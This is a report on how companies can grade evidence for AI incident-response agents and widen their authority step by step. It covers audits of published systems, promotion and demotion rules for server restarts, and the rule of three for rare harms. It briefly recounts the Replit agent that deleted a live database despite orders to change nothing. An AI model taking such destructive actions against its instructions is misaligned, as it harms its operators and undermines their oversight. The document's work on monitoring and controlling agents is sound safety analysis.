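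| E3: Deployment or user study | Engineers use the agent for six months | That people use it | That incidents end sooner or do less damage |
| E4: Controlled production outcome | The agent handles half the alerts, chosen at random, and engineers handle the rest | Whether it improves recovery, and at what cost in side effects | Harm too rare to occur during the trial |

Replaying past incidents gives the agent the benefit of hindsight because the records include data that engineers collected once they suspected the cause. The records also show only the results of what the engineers did. If they rolled back the release, nobody can tell from the records whether the restart the agent proposed would have helped.

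Evidence with a higher grade is not always more convincing. One diagnostic study in the survey used more than 100,000 past incidents and received a grade of E2, while the Nissist study, with 20 engineers and five incidents, received E3. The larger study is probably better evidence of accuracy, and the smaller one is probably better evidence of whether engineers can work with the tool.

Zhao and colleagues grade only the tested component. RCACopilot, a tool for diagnosing cloud incidents, has a data collector that runs in production, but its developers tested the language model's diagnoses on a year of past incidents. The collector's long use in production is therefore not evidence for the diagnoses.

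#### Claims and settings

Zhao and colleagues also rank test settings from least to most like real work: fixed datasets, replay, a sandbox, shadow mode and a canary. A sandbox is an isolated copy of the system where the agent can try its repairs. In shadow mode, the agent follows live incidents but changes nothing. A canary lets it make narrow, reversible changes to a small part of the live system. Under their rule, claims about an agent may never go beyond the most realistic setting in which it has been tested, so fixing every leak in a sandbox does not show that it can fix leaks in the live system.

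The rule limits what the company may claim, but it still allows the company to try an agent in production, which is the only way to get evidence that the agent acts safely there. For example, the company can limit the agent to a canary on one of 40 payment servers and use the results to decide whether to give it more authority.

### Two audits of published systems

Zhao and colleagues applied their levels to 22 language-model systems for online services, and Bilal and colleagues did something similar for 13 systems in network and IT operations.

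| What the system did | Zhao and colleagues | Bilal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Only advised | 14 | 1 |
| Investigated with read-only access | 6 | 7 |
| Proposed changes, or made them under approval or other limits | 0 | 5 |
| Ran a closed loop | 2, within narrow limits | 0 |

The two closed-loop systems were Nissist, with E3 evidence, and STRATUS, with E1. Twelve of the 22 systems had some E3 evidence, but most of it concerned advice or investigation. None had E4 evidence, and the only E4 result Zhao and colleagues found anywhere was for Narya, which predates today's language models. They explain that evidence is more limited for agents with more authority because testing an agent's actions in production exposes the service to the errors the test is meant to measure.

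Zhao and colleagues found no evaluations of systems that act under approval, which is why the third row shows zero. This is awkward for operators because acting under approval is the natural next step for a company that already has a read-only agent.

Bilal and colleagues found five systems that could propose or make limited changes. Four of them carried out changes, but only one of the five had evidence from real operations rather than a test environment. None showed the full sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback.

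Bilal and colleagues use invented figures to show how a study could test an agent's use of rollback. The agent installs a network change 40 times in a sandbox, with a fault planted in half of the runs. If it rolls back 18 of the 20 faulty changes and two of the 20 sound ones, it has caught 90% of the faults and needlessly undone 10% of the sound changes. Reporting only that it rolled back half of all changes would omit both rates.

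#### Why the counts differ

Much of the difference between the audits comes from how the reviewers classified the systems. Zhao and colleagues count RCACopilot as a copilot because it collects evidence through steps fixed in advance, while Bilal and colleagues count any system that collects evidence with tools as an analyst, even if the steps are fixed. Bilal and colleagues treat OpenRCA as a benchmark, but Zhao and colleagues include its test agent among the read-only investigators.

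One 2024 experiment, in which a language model wrote repair scripts for online services, seems to appear in both reviews. Zhao and colleagues classify it as advice, because a script that runs successfully in a test may still be unsafe in production. Bilal and colleagues cite it as a reason to classify some systems as able to make limited changes. The reviews' samples overlap, so adding them to get 35 systems would count some twice.

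The classifications are also somewhat uncertain. Bilal and colleagues did not have two people code the systems independently. There are also only 13 systems, so moving one system to a different row changes that row's share by nearly eight percentage points.

Both searches ended in August 2026 and could have missed agents that companies run privately. Bilal and colleagues note that companies describe some agents only in engineering reports or product documents, or not at all. Malik describes a network system that repairs devices in production, but it does not appear in Zhao and colleagues' tables. It would probably rate E3, because Malik reports deployment results but no controlled comparison. The audits are therefore good evidence that public proof is scarce, but they don't reliably measure how many agents already have write access.

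### A promotion path for restarts

A company that cannot rely on published evidence has to collect its own. ExxonMobil's reviewers set an agent's permissions according to its capability and the risks of its task, and a promotion path then changes those permissions as results come in. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends widening authority one class of action at a time and not counting evidence from one class toward another, so even a thousand successful restarts would not justify letting an agent roll back a release.

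Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with an action that is frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. Restarting a payment server fits most of this description. Nobody can undo a restart, but if the agent restarts one server at a time, the other 39 can carry the traffic. The thresholds below are invented, and a real company would set its own.

| Stage | What the agent does | Moves up when | Moves down when |
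|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Records the restarts it would make, while engineers handle the incidents without seeing its choices | Reviewers agree with at least 95 of 100 choices and find none dangerous | It is already at the lowest stage |
| Approved use | Requests each restart and waits for an engineer | 300 restarts have done no harm, engineers have refused planted bad requests, and a manager signs off | It makes one dangerous request, or engineers refuse over 5% of requests for two weeks |
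| Limited autonomous use | Restarts one server at a time, up to five a day, but never during the holiday sales | A manager approves each wider limit separately | A restart does harm, over 5% of restarts are needless for two weeks, or the model, tools or telemetry change |

Each stage produces different evidence. Shadow running tests the agent's choices but not their effects, because no restart takes place. Approved use shows the effects of only those restarts that engineers allow. Suppose the agent requests 320 restarts, engineers refuse 20, and the other 300 do no harm. If five of the refused restarts would have caused an outage, the agent acting alone would have done harm in about 1.6% of restarts. The company should therefore review the refused requests as well as the completed restarts.

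#### Criteria for moving up

Malik's system has to meet thresholds on five measures over a minimum period before it gets more authority: how often it resolves incidents correctly, how long it takes, how often it acts needlessly, how often it has to roll back, and how often people override it. This makes it harder for an agent to earn promotion by doing well on one measure and badly on another, such as by restarting servers quickly but needlessly.

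*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) bases promotion mainly on how often people have to correct the agent. The correction rate must be below a set limit and lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier, and a person must authorise the promotion. An agent that never needed correcting could therefore never move up, because its correction rate could not fall. A low limit without the requirement to improve would avoid this.

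Weber and Taneja note that corrections may also be rare because reviewers have stopped looking, and they recommend planting occasional test cases. For restarts, the company could insert clearly wrong requests that its software will never carry out, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. If engineers approve most of these, their approval of real requests is weak evidence that those requests are sound. Weber and Taneja tested the quality of their software's written answers but did not test the promotion rule.

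The policy in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires evidence for any change that permits at least one consequential action the agent could not take before. Raising the limit from five restarts a day to six would qualify. Without such a rule, a company could expand an agent's authority through a series of small settings changes that nobody reviews.

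#### Moving back down

Demotion should be faster than promotion. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, recommends at least three work cycles before the first promotion, five before the next and eight before the last. Demotion follows immediately after a critical error, and any team member can trigger it without formal approval. This imbalance makes sense for restarts because wrongly demoting a good agent adds a few minutes of waiting per incident, while trusting a bad one could cause an outage.

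Some demotions can be automatic. Malik's system demotes itself for one type of incident if failures of that type exceed a limit, and can fall back to giving advice if failures rise across all types. An agent close to a limit might then gain and lose authority every few days, which would confuse the engineers on call. A waiting period before the next promotion prevents this. The record of promotions and demotions should be stored where the agent cannot edit it, as *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* requires.

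### What 300 harmless restarts prove

Suppose the agent completes 300 restarts without harm. The true rate of harm could still be about 1%.

If each restart has a probability *p* of doing harm, and restarts are independent, the chance of *n* harmless restarts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A harm rate is hard to believe if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, therefore satisfies

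(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. With 300 restarts it gives 3/300, or 1%. The table assumes that the payment servers need five restarts a day.

| Restarts without harm | Highest plausible harm rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 6 days |
| 300 | 1% | 2 months |
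| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 16 years |

At five restarts a day, a harm rate of 1% means one harmful restart every 20 days on average. The actual rate may be far lower, but the company can't tell from this record. After a single harmful restart, the company would need a longer trial, about 470 restarts in total, to support the same 1% limit.

Even these figures hold only if the company notices every harm and future restarts resemble past ones. If all 300 restarts took place on quiet nights, they are weak evidence about restarts during the holiday sales. If 200 of them were responses to the same leak, the record contains much less information than 300 independent restarts would. Bilal and colleagues ask for rare harms to be reported together with the number of opportunities for them to occur, so that nobody concludes from a lack of incidents that there is no risk.

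### Objections to earned authority

#### The model keeps changing

An agent's track record applies only to the combination of model, instructions and tools that produced it. If the supplier replaces the model, the 300 restarts are weak evidence of how the new one will behave. Zhao and colleagues would revoke a promotion whenever the evidence, the tools' interface or the limits on the agent change materially. If each promotion requires two months of approved use, an agent whose model changes every two months would never act alone.

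However, some of the evidence does not depend on the model. If separate software limits the agent to one server at a time, tests of that limit remain valid under a new model. The company can also rerun stored incidents with the new model and compare its choices with the old model's, which might take an afternoon. Under Zhao and colleagues' rule, the comparison would support only claims about replay, so the agent should still return to approved use for a while. That period could be shorter if the new model makes the same choices and the limits on its actions are tight.

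#### Disasters are too rare to appear in a trial

The agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's live database on Replit might well have passed a month's trial, because the combination of conditions that preceded the deletion might not occur in an ordinary month. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) identifies that combination: the agent had orders to change nothing, its job appeared to require altering the database, and it held credentials for the live system.

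The paper proposes turning reports of such incidents into tests that run offline on any model. Each test includes a matched control and repeated runs, because a model may behave differently each time. A supplier could repeat the tests before every release, which also helps with the problem of changing models. For the payment agent, a company could recreate the Replit conditions 300 times in a sandbox without risking real orders.

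Such tests cover only the kinds of disaster that someone has already reported. The rule of three also applies to these tests, so an agent that passes all 300 runs could still delete the database in 1% of similar situations. For the worst outcomes, removing the agent's permission is safer than collecting more evidence.

#### Waiting has a cost

Each month that an agent still needs approval to act can bring longer outages. Malik's figures, which show hours cut to minutes, suggest how much time may be lost. If an engineer takes ten minutes to approve each restart, 300 approvals add 50 hours of slow payments.

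The rule of three can help a company decide how long to wait. Let *d* be the delay that each approval causes, and *C* the length of the outage that a harmful restart causes. After *n* harmless restarts, acting alone should cost no more than 3*C*/*n* minutes per restart on average. This is less than the delay when

*n* > 3*C*/*d*.

If a harmful restart causes a 90-minute outage and approval takes ten minutes, the company needs only 27 harmless restarts, or about six days, before it can drop approval. Requiring 300 would be excessive. If a bad restart could damage stored orders and cause 2,970 minutes of outage, the number rises to 891, or about six months. The calculation assumes that engineers catch every harmful restart, so it probably overstates the benefit of approval. It also treats a minute of slow payments as equal to a minute of outage, which understates that benefit.

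For some actions, no realistic trial would be long enough. If deleting the wrong order database would stop payments for 30 days, the agent would need almost 13,000 harmless deletions before it could act alone. Jarmak's scheme therefore includes a minimum set of actions that always need approval, however good the agent's record is.
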